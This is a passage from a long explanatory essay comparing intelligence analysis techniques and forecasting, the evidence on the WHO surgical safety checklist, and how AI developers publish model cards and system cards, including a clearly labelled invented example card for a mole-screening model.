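The other reason is random inconsistency. With 12 facts and four tribes, an analyst has to fill in 48 ratings, and the instructions do not define "consistent". One analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. The formulas that outperformed clinicians did so partly by treating every case the same way, whereas every number in a matrix still comes from the analyst's judgment.

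### A record that others can check

Supporters of SATs argue that the techniques make analysts' reasoning easier to check, as well as improving accuracy. Heuer's chapter recommends ACH for controversial questions, where analysts may want an "audit trail" of what they considered. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine other explanations. If the agencies had listed their assumptions about Iraq, a sceptical reader could have asked what each one was based on, even if the analysts had not changed their minds.

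This is the best argument for the techniques, and experiments that measure only accuracy cannot refute it. But a record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. A reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning, though the reviewer could at least have seen the mismatch and asked about it. Artner and colleagues found a similar weakness in real reports, most of which did not explain how analysts had arrived at their alternative futures. They also listed as an open question whether readers of intelligence think the techniques improve it.

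### Forecasters who kept score

No one can measure analysts' accuracy unless they state probabilities, and many have long been reluctant to do so. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped create the CIA's system of estimates, asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed fixed percentages for such expressions, but many colleagues disliked the idea.

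Opponents of numerical probabilities argue that numbers suggest a precision nobody has, and that a politician may mistake 70% for a guarantee. Both worries are reasonable, but the politician is no better off with a phrase that could mean 20% or 80%. As a compromise, the 2015 version of the analytic standards gives each term a range, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts can still use the word without a number, which makes it hard to measure how accurate their forecasts are.

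In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Teams gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, and the organisers scored them by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives ten events an 80% chance, eight of which happen, has an average score of

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

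The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Its leaders randomly assigned some of them to take a short course in probability or to work in groups, which let the leaders measure what helped. They combined the forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and the journalist Dan Gardner, the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. This is much stronger evidence than any for SATs, because the forecasters committed to hundreds of predictions before anyone knew the answers.

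In the tribe experiment, a simple correction by Mandel and colleagues also made the British analysts' answers more accurate. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers would subtract five points from each. This correction reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Part of that gain was a statistical effect of averaging, since random numbers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which it did not do for random numbers.

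The agencies had been running their own prediction market since 2010, in which staff with security clearances forecast events. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found it more accurate than written intelligence reports. The comparison was not quite fair, because the market's forecasters were volunteers who received clear feedback and were under less pressure than analysts who write for policymakers. Despite the market's results, the agencies did not make such forecasts a regular part of their reports. When Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) asked national security officials why, the officials blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what forecasting platforms could do.

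American agencies therefore spread SATs, despite weak evidence of their accuracy, and made little use of a forecasting method with strong evidence. The evidence led them to fund more research on forecasting, but not to change how most analysts worked. A law supported the use of SATs, and the techniques were aimed at the unexamined assumptions that the inquiries had identified as a problem. SATs are also safer for the people who use them. An analyst who filled in a matrix and turns out to be wrong can show that she followed the procedure, while a forecaster who gave a 90% probability to something that never happened has that forecast on her record. Managers can likewise tell Congress how many analysts they have trained, but accuracy scores might embarrass them. Although accuracy is one of the official analytic standards, Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' quality reviews did not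 try to measure it.

Self-protection probably explains only part of the resistance, because forecasting tournaments suit only some intelligence work. They need questions with a clear answer within a reasonable time, such as whether a government will fall by June. A minister may need to know what a foreign leader wants or how a new missile works, and she cannot learn that from a probability alone.

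Governments still use both approaches. Britain has its own forecasting platform for officials called Cosmic Bazaar. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, described SATs as still in common use 21 years after the American law.

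## The surgical safety checklist

Hospitals had a striking result to support the surgical safety checklist when they adopted it, unlike the intelligence agencies with their SATs. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals reported that deaths after surgery fell by almost half once operating teams began going through a short list aloud. England and Ontario soon made the list compulsory. But researchers who later studied all of Ontario's hospitals found no clear fall in deaths, and surgeons have since argued about whether the list had failed or the hospitals had hardly used it.

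### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

The idea for the checklist came from aviation. In 1935, Boeing's Model 299 bomber crashed at the Army's flight competition. It had four engines and gave its pilot much more to attend to than earlier aircraft did, and he forgot to release a lock that kept the control surfaces still while the plane was parked. Releasing the lock was easy, so the checklist that test pilots wrote afterwards listed simple steps that every pilot knew but might forget, rather than explaining how to fly. They kept it short enough to fit on an index card. The Army went on to buy nearly 13,000 of the aircraft, later known as the B-17.

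The success of checklists in aviation is easy to overstate. According to Catchpole (2015), they were only one of many changes to design and procedure that reduced aircraft accidents. Surgeons also lack one of the reasons pilots have to use a checklist. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a retired surgeon and patient safety pioneer, pointed out that a pilot goes down with the plane, whereas the patient bears nearly all the consequences of a surgeon's mistake.

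### Three pauses in one operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and a team that included Gawande turned them into a list of 19 items. The operating team stops three times to go through the list. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the items and reports a test of them.

The first pause, the sign-in, comes before she has the anaesthetic, while she can still answer questions. She confirms her name, the operation, the side and her consent to a nurse and an anaesthetist, who check that her left side is marked. They also ask about allergies, check the device that measures the oxygen in her blood, and consider whether her airway will be hard to manage. If she might lose more than half a litre of blood, they make sure they can replace it quickly. These problems are much easier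 to handle before she is unconscious.

The second pause, the time-out, comes just before the surgeon cuts. Everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms again who the patient is and what they are about to do. The surgeon describes any unusual steps and estimates how long the operation will take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns, such as a missing instrument. They also check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotic within the past hour and that the scans on display belong to the patient. Leape thinks the introductions matter because people who feel part of the team will treat the patient's safety as their own responsibility, not only the surgeon's.

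The third pause, the sign-out, takes place before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles, sponges and instruments, so that none is left inside the patient. The nurse also reads out the label on the tissue sample, because a wrong name could give one patient's diagnosis to another. The team reports any faulty equipment and discusses what the patient will need during recovery.

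### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. They recorded what happened to 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed 3,955 more patients in the same operating rooms. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32). Major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

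The difference is too large to put down to chance, but there was no comparison group, so the checklist's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that improved in those months. The researchers kept the study to less than a year to limit this problem. Besides introducing the checklist, they told each hospital where its care had fallen short, visited it and helped to train the staff, and any of these could have improved care.

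The results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist worked in some places but not in others. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got the right antibiotic at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At one in a rich country, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain that fall, but nobody measured how well the teams talked to each other, and the cause could also be unrelated to the checklist.

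In the four rich-country hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from roughly 18 deaths to 11, a difference that chance could easily explain. Complications also fell, and that change was statistically significant. The study was therefore good evidence that the checklist would save lives in poorer hospitals, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in London or Toronto.

Governments began adopting the checklist before the distinction was settled. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes when the study came out. No single scandal had prompted them, although a well-known 1999 report had attributed at least 44,000 deaths a year in the United States to medical errors. Vats and Moorthy's *Practical challenges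 of introducing WHO surgical checklist* reports that the National Patient Safety Agency told every National Health Service trust in England and Wales to adopt a version by February 2010. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used a checklist from July 2010.

### What surgeons disliked about it

Leape had once used a kind of checklist himself. The night before an operation he seldom did, he wrote the steps on a card and memorised them, but it never occurred to him to put the card on the wall. When the interviewer asked whether that would have been embarrassing, he said he supposed so, because surgeons feel they must project competence. A surgeon who uses a public checklist admits to nurses and trainees that he might forget even basic facts, such as which kidney to remove.

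MJA InSight (2014) reported that some opponents called compulsory checklists "cookbook medicine" and others saw them as one more form to tick. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* quotes surgeons who found the lists too long and full of items irrelevant to the case. One surgeon, who was also a pilot, said his flying checklist worked because it was short. In *Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist* (Palm and Braut, 2024), front-line staff in Norway also described problems with how hospitals divided responsibility for the list.

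In Alberta, some staff had worked one way for their whole careers, and others worried about delay. Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists* (2015) reports that an evaluation at a Calgary hospital found no significant increase in the length of operations. Doug Hedden, one of the surgeons leading the province's programme, added that "there's nothing more inefficient than having a significant complication". That is true, but it persuades only someone who already believes the checklist prevents complications.

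Most staff say they would want the checklist if they were the patient. For *Surgical Teams' Attitudes About Surgical Safety and the Surgical Safety Checklist*, Urban, Burian and colleagues surveyed operating-room staff in five rich countries. Of those who answered the question, 94% wanted a team to use the checklist on them or a close relative, but only 48% said their own colleagues fully stopped what they were doing to take part. The response rate was about 1%, half of the respondents were nurses and only 160 were surgeons, so we can't infer much about surgeons in general from either figure. In the survey of children's surgeons, which used a stricter question, 63% strongly agreed that they would want the checklist for their own child's operation, and 55% thought checklists made patients safer.

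A patient gets any benefit the checklist offers without doing the work, so staff could want it used on themselves without having much faith in it. Their answers are good evidence that few staff think the checklist does harm, but not that it saves lives. The answers also suggest that the resistance is partly about who does the work. In the survey by Urban and colleagues, 63% of nurses said checklists made the health system more efficient, compared with 27% of surgeons and anaesthetists. A nurse usually led the checklist, although three-quarters of respondents thought the surgeon should.

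Some staff come to value the checklist after using it. In *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, 10 of 13 nurses described moving from scepticism to appreciation, and one recalled that many colleagues had first seen it as "just more paperwork". Psychologists who tried preregistration also tended to view it more favourably afterwards. In both cases, the people who talk to researchers may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

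### What the 9% measured

English hospitals reported that they used the checklist almost every time. Critics often answer with a figure of 9%, which is the share of operations in which teams made any attempt at the sign-out, the last of the checklist's three pauses. The figure comes from *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), a study in which researchers observed 294 operations at five British hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 257 operations (87%) and the sign-out in 26 (8.8%).

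Later accounts describe the 9% figure differently. *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, an article in The Hospitalist, quotes Leape as giving it for "postsurgical checklists", which is close to correct. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, wrote that staff followed "critical elements" in just 9% of cases. Almost nine in ten teams attempted the pause that contains the final check of the patient's identity and the operation site, but a reader of Gawande's account would conclude that nine in ten skipped that check.

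Many of those time-out attempts were poor, and teams shared all the required information in only 48% of the 294 operations. The type of surgery made no difference to how often teams attempted the time-out, but the rate varied widely between hospitals, from 42% of operations at the worst to 100% at the best.

According to the study, sign-outs are missed because the pause does not fit how theatres normally work. The children's surgeons' answers give some support to this, since 84% said they always did the check before the first cut but only 29% said they always did the one at the end. If people who do the rest of the list keep leaving out the same part, the designers should probably move or shorten that part before anyone blames the surgeons.

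### No effect, poor use or too little time

David Urbach, a surgeon in Toronto, led the study that started the dispute. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covered more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, and compared outcomes in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in three months afterwards. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the adjusted risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death, where 1 means no change, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise.

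None of the 101 hospitals had a significant change in deaths after adopting the checklist. Complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals.

Gawande objected that the study was too small, since a fifth of the operations were on eyes and hardly anyone dies from eye surgery. He is right that it could have missed a small effect. If the checklist cut deaths by 9%, a study of this size had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. But it was easily large enough to detect the near-halving of deaths that his team reported, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction that large in Ontario.

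Gawande and Leape also thought three months was too short to see an effect. Gawande wrote that in American veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to start falling. Yet Haynes and colleagues had resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use and had mostly finished within three months. Gawande's answer is that a whole province cannot change in weeks, as a few eager hospitals can. That is plausible, but it makes the argument about how well the hospitals used the checklist rather than how much time had passed.

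Leape wrote that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because it "was not actually used". Almost every hospital there reported close to 100% compliance. Hospitals usually relied on a nurse to mark the checklist as done for each operation, and no independent observer was present. Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. If faithful use cuts deaths by 47%, faithful use by about a fifth of teams would be expected to produce the 9% fall. Gawande's claim that the roll-out involved no team training was less fair, because 97 hospitals reported some special programme or teaching, though its quality is unknown.

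Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) complained in their reply, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, that few critics had even considered that the checklist might not work. Canadian hospitals had long required staff to mark the site and confirm who the patient was, so the list added less than it seemed to. They also thought the original result too good to be true, because far fewer than half of surgical deaths are preventable even with perfect care. Their source for this was a 1999 study by Gawande that Haynes and colleagues had cited to show that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable. Both can be correct, and together they make a large fall in complications more believable than a halving of deaths.

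Urbach and colleagues also warned that results can be biased because teams skip the checklist most often for the sickest patients. That bias does not affect the eight-hospital study, which enrolled every eligible patient in the chosen rooms whether or not the team used the list. They acknowledged that their Ontario study was itself a before-and-after comparison. It is strong evidence that ordering hospitals to publish their checklist use did little for patients in the first few months, but it does not show what effect the checklist has when a team uses it properly.

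### Trials and programmes with more support

Urbach and colleagues wanted randomised trials, and two Norwegian hospitals ran one. In this stepped-wedge trial, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, in random order. During the rollout, some specialties were using the checklist while others were still waiting to start, so a general improvement in the hospitals would show up in both groups.

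In a trial of 4,475 operations, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial because the two groups had different mixes of surgery, and because the analysis left out operations in which the team had not complied, about a quarter of those in the checklist phase. The patients left out may well have been sicker.

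Even if the missing patients had complications at the old rate of 19.9%, the overall rate would still have dropped to about 13.7%. The improvement would disappear only if about 44% of them had complications, more than twice the old rate. The difference in case mix partly put the checklist group at a disadvantage, since it included more emergencies. The trial included only five specialties, so it is not conclusive, but it is the best evidence that a checklist can reduce complications in a rich country.

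The same review describes a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients at one Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding were less common with the checklist, but the total rate of complications did not differ. The same staff treated both groups, so they may have carried habits from checklist operations into the others, hiding some of the benefit.

Three larger programmes gave hospitals much more help than Ontario did, and all three reported fewer deaths.

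| Programme | How hospitals got the checklist | Deaths among their surgical patients | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | An order to publish how often they used it | 0.71% to 0.65% | None |
| US veterans' hospitals | A day of team training, then coaching | 1.7% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 1.4% in hospitals still waiting |
| South Carolina | A voluntary programme with training | 3.4% to 2.8% | 3.5% to 3.7% in the state's other hospitals |
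| Scotland | A national programme with local champions | Flat for three years, then down about 0.06 points a year | None at first |

Gawande reports that deaths at the veterans' hospitals fell by 18% compared with controls. In the original study, by Neily and colleagues (2010), the 74 trained hospitals had 18% fewer deaths than before, while deaths at the 34 untrained hospitals fell by 7%. The trained hospitals had also started with a higher death rate, and both groups ended at about the same rate. Hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year whatever they do, so the training probably caused only part of the fall.

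In South Carolina, Haynes led a study that compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others. Death rates in the two groups had been moving in parallel, then diverged in favour of the hospitals that completed it. This is encouraging, but hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it probably have better managers, who may have improved other things as well.

The death rate among surgical patients in Scotland fell below 0.5% for the first time in 2011, and Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found no similar improvement among hospital patients who had no operation. Gawande adds that the Scottish government counted more than 9,000 lives saved. Few of those can be due to the checklist, because Scotland has roughly 450,000 surgical admissions a year, and a death rate that drops by 0.06 percentage points each year would save about 1,600 people over three years.

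Each of these programmes has a different weakness, so the apparent benefit is probably not all false. Together with the Norwegian trial, they make Leape's view that Ontario hardly used the checklist more likely than Urbach's suggestion that the checklist has no effect. They do not support the idea that a well-run hospital can halve its deaths by adopting the checklist.

### Leaders and feedback in Alberta, Michigan and England

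Alberta also made the checklist standard policy, but it put surgeons in charge. In John Kortbeek's first year as head of surgery in the Calgary area, his staff operated on the wrong site four times. He thought this was an anomaly until it happened four times in each of the next two years. Hospitals soon reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but an audit by observers found that teams had completed it properly in 41% of operations.

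The health service then repeated the audit every month and sent each hospital its own results. Auditors also recorded "good catches", such as an allergy that the team had missed until someone read out the list, because these might persuade sceptics. "You cannot just dictate policy and expect people to line up," Kortbeek told Healthy Debate. By 2014 the audited rate was above 90%.

He also said that Calgary had had no wrong-site operations since it introduced the checklist in 2011. If the average had still been four a year, the chance of three years without one would be less than 1 in 100,000, so something had almost certainly changed. Wrong-site operations are so rare, and so seldom fatal, that Urbach's study could not have detected such an improvement in Ontario. However, Alberta had published no figures on deaths or complications, and the count of wrong-site operations comes from Kortbeek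 himself.

The Michigan intensive-care programme had shown earlier how much work a checklist can require. Nichols reports that the programme cut infections by up to 66% over 18 months and saved an estimated 1,500 lives. Leape explained that before a hospital could join, its chief executive had to sign a letter promising to meet the team regularly. The team had to include a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and had to collect and submit data. Staff spent five months on training and preparation before they began. Leape exaggerates when he says that 68 hospitals eliminated these infections totally, but he is right about how much effort the programme took.

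When England repeated the programme, infections in adult units fell by 60%, but the programme itself seems to have added little, because units still waiting to join improved just as fast. Michigan had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of its fall in infections would have happened anyway. The English programme was also weaker in practice, since few units used the checklist at the bedside as intended.

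Leape concluded that Ontario should not have made the surgical checklist compulsory, because "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm". Trial registration counts against this as a general rule, since the medical editors required it when most trials were still unregistered, and it became normal within three years. But registration is easier to check than proper use of the checklist, because an editor can look up a registration in a minute, while a ministry cannot tell from a ticked box whether a surgeon stopped to listen.

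Mandates and local leadership also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Alberta had a policy, Scotland had a national programme, and Pronovost's nurses in Baltimore could stop a doctor only because the hospital had authorised them to. Ontario and England mostly lacked people who watched operations and gave the teams feedback. Alberta provides the clearest evidence that such feedback changes what teams do. The evidence that it also saves lives is indirect, because the programmes that offered feedback also offered training and had enthusiastic leaders.

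Hospitals that adopt the checklist have to pay for training and monthly audits. Leape guessed that implementing it properly in one American state would cost $10 million for the checklist alone, and he expected legislators to think him crazy. Avery Nathens, chief of surgery at a Toronto hospital, told Healthy Debate that the checklist "costs nothing and it's risk free", which describes the sheet of paper but leaves out the training and audits.

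### Recent evidence on compliance and outcomes

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 assumes the checklist works and measures whether teams comply with it. Mohammed, Abobakr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance*, called the checklist a validated tool and examined whether teaching raised its use at a hospital in Omdurman, Sudan. Shrestha and Medhasi (2026), in *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, audited the checklists of 50 neurosurgery patients in Kathmandu and repeated the claim that the checklist halves deaths.

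Overall compliance rates can hide the most important gaps. In *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance*, an audit of 200 operations, staff confirmed the patient's identity, procedure and consent every time, but marked the surgical site in only 42% of cases and recorded known allergies in 64%.

*Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics*, a 2025 review, describes one of the few studies that followed both compliance and outcomes, an audit of 965 patients at one unit. After a teaching programme for staff, compliance rose from 7.9% to 96.9%. Complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. An audit of this size would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a 36% cut in complications, the reduction the checklist appeared to produce in the eight-hospital study. The result is therefore weak support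 for Urbach's view, although he could cite it as a case where teams used the list and patients hardly benefited.

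## Model cards and system cards for AI models

The developers of an AI model seldom know who will use it, so they can't share what they know in person, as a surgical team does when it spends a few minutes going through its checklist. Someone may build a phone app around a model trained to spot skin cancer in hospital photographs, without learning that very few of those photographs showed dark skin. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with every model, and report in it how well the model works for different groups of people.

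When model cards were introduced, developers usually reported accuracy as one figure for a whole test set. No accident had forced them to report more, and for years no law required it. Model cards became common anyway, but developers have been much more willing to explain how to run a model than how it fails.

### A card for an invented model

MoleCheck is an imaginary model that helps family doctors decide from a photograph of a mole whether to send the patient to a skin specialist. Its card has the nine headings of the 2019 template.

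| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | MoleCheck 2, an image classifier from March 2026, with an address for reporting problems |
| Intended use | Helping family doctors decide whom to refer. Patients should not use it to rule out cancer |
| Factors | Skin tone and age may affect accuracy |
| Metrics | Share of cancerous moles flagged, and share of harmless moles flagged by mistake |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 cancerous and 5,000 harmless moles from three hospitals |
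| Training data | 60,000 photographs, 94% of them of lighter skin |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | A missed cancer can kill the patient |
| Caveats and recommendations | Do not rely on a reassuring result for a patient with darker skin |

Under "quantitative analyses", the developers report how many of the cancerous moles the model flagged.

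| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 279 of 300 (93%) | 558 of 600 (93%) | 837 of 900 (93%) |
| Darker skin | 20 of 40 (50%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Everyone | 299 of 340 (88%) | 601 of 660 (91%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

A developer who gave only the overall figure could truthfully report 90%. Separate results for the two age groups, 88% and 91%, would not raise concern either. The model misses half of the cancers in younger patients with darker skin, but this shows up only when results are broken down by age and skin tone together, which is why Mitchell and colleagues asked for combinations. Forty moles is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%, so a careful developer would include that range in the card too.

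OpenAI published a table of this kind in November 2026, for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black at least two and a half times as often as the others. Mitchell is one of the article's five authors.

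A system card is a longer document about a whole product, such as a chatbot. The product includes the trained model and the filters, standing instructions and tools the company has added to it. Companies publish system cards with their major releases, and usually report tests of whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. They use the names loosely. Google, for example, calls its reports on its Gemini models "model cards".

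### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the largest public website for sharing AI models, where developers can upload a model with or without a card. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, counted 55,280 models there in July 2022 and found non-empty cards for 39.62% of them. They found dataset cards, which describe where the data came from and what its flaws are, for 28.48% of datasets. Three months later, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 43%.

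The missing cards mattered less than these figures suggest, because models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. In *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues found in early 2024 that nobody had downloaded almost half of the models on the site, so cards for those models would have helped very few people. Developers also left information out of the cards they did write, which is more worrying.

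| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards and found a section on ethical considerations in just one.

The newest count for the whole site is higher, with *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) finding cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. Part of the increase comes from software that writes a card whenever a developer adapts an existing model. About 30% of adapted models had cards labelled as automatically generated, and an adapted model's card was on average half as long as the original's. If software had written 30% of all the cards, people would have written cards for 47% of models, slightly more than the 2022 figure,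 which also included some automatic cards.

Nearly every popular model now has a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, and 75% of the 500 had content specifically about safety. Much of that content was too vague to use. For example, a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" leaves out when this happens and how anyone tested for it.

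Estimates for less popular models are lower but also less reliable. By 2026 the site held 2.9 million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract information on the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and found limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%. But the software found no intended use for any model, which can't be right, so it probably missed many limitations as well. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which relied on a manual reading of 18 popular cards, found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

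### Fields that bring in users

The site's design explains some of this pattern. Each card starts with labels that software can read, such as the model's task, language and licence. Visitors can filter searches by these labels, so a developer who leaves out the language will lose some of the people looking for a model in that language. The standard template also has a section on bias, risks and limitations, but Chae and colleagues note that it is optional. Filling it in does not help anyone find the model and may put potential users off.

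Developers of popular models supply what a new user needs to get started. Of the 18 popular cards, 17 contained sample code. *Learning From the Best* studies what correlates with popularity, so it can't show that the code attracted the users. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 cards and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 20% discussed how to interpret its outputs. Suryani and colleagues found a licence for about a third of models or fewer across the site, compared with 73% of the more popular models that Erfan and colleagues examined. A company's lawyers are likely to ask about the licence before they let anyone use a model.

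However, among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how much its card covered risks and conditions of use. Cards from the same developer resembled each other, which suggests that a developer's own habits matter more than pressure from users.

Automation can fill in some neglected sections of model cards. Of the few cards with an environmental section in 2022, 85% had one because a training tool had calculated the carbon emissions and written the section. Software can measure electricity use without the developer's help, but somebody has to collect the photographs needed to test whether a model fails on darker skin.

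### Why developers leave out the difficult parts

Developers often say they have no time for documentation. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed cards in an average of 40 minutes each, far less work than training a model. But the employee did not have to run new tests, while MoleCheck's developers might need months to find enough cancerous moles on darker skin. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason to skip a basic card, but a much stronger reason to leave out results by group.

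Lack of credit may matter as much. For a 2021 paper, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many did this work on top of their official jobs, and it counted for little in their companies' performance measures.

In 2020 Michael Madaio and three colleagues described how 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies helped to design a checklist for fairness in AI. The practitioners said that fairness work in their companies depended on a few enthusiasts, who could damage their standing by slowing a product down. They worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without discussing anything. Yet many thought a checklist could help by giving the enthusiasts an official reason to raise a problem. Local leaders in some English intensive-care units had used a national programme in the same way.

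Some developers do not know whom they are writing for. Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer a standard set of questions about their own datasets. The practitioners had trouble judging what a stranger would need to know, and did not see how the questions related to using AI responsibly. Hugging Face's research found that people struggled most with the sections on uses and limitations, which also depend most on imagining a reader.

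These are small studies, and people who agree to spend an afternoon designing a fairness checklist probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. They may also be reluctant to admit that they fear exposure. Rodriguez and colleagues call the fear of criticism or even legal liability a major obstacle to openness in companies. The fear is reasonable, since a company that publishes a table like MoleCheck's gives a patient's lawyer evidence that it knew about the problem.

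### Conferences that made documentation compulsory

Unlike Hugging Face, research conferences can refuse a paper. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their results. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters. The conference had also begun to encourage authors to submit code, so the increase cannot be attributed to the checklist alone.

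In 2020 NeurIPS went further and required authors to write a statement about their paper's possible effects on society. Authors complied, but many were unsure what the organisers wanted, and a theorist with a result about algorithms could find little to say. The following year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a question about harmful effects in a longer checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues studied the statements and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives.

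Ian Magnusson and colleagues (2023) examined 10,405 checklist responses from natural language processing conferences. They found that authors reported more technical details after the checklist was introduced, although only 46% of submissions claimed to make their code public. A reviewer can see whether a paper reports its settings or links to its code, and can ask for either if it is missing. Reviewers can't check a prediction about society in the same way, so an author could satisfy the 2020 rule with a paragraph of generalities.

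### System cards at the largest developers

OpenAI published a short model card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and a system card for the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities and limits of their significant new models. The companies faced no penalty for breaking this promise, but a company that released a major model without a report could now expect to be questioned about it.

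In 2025 several companies released models without a card or published the card late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card only in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the company publicly. The White House promise covered significant models, and each company decided which of its models were significant. A late card can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model on the day it comes out.

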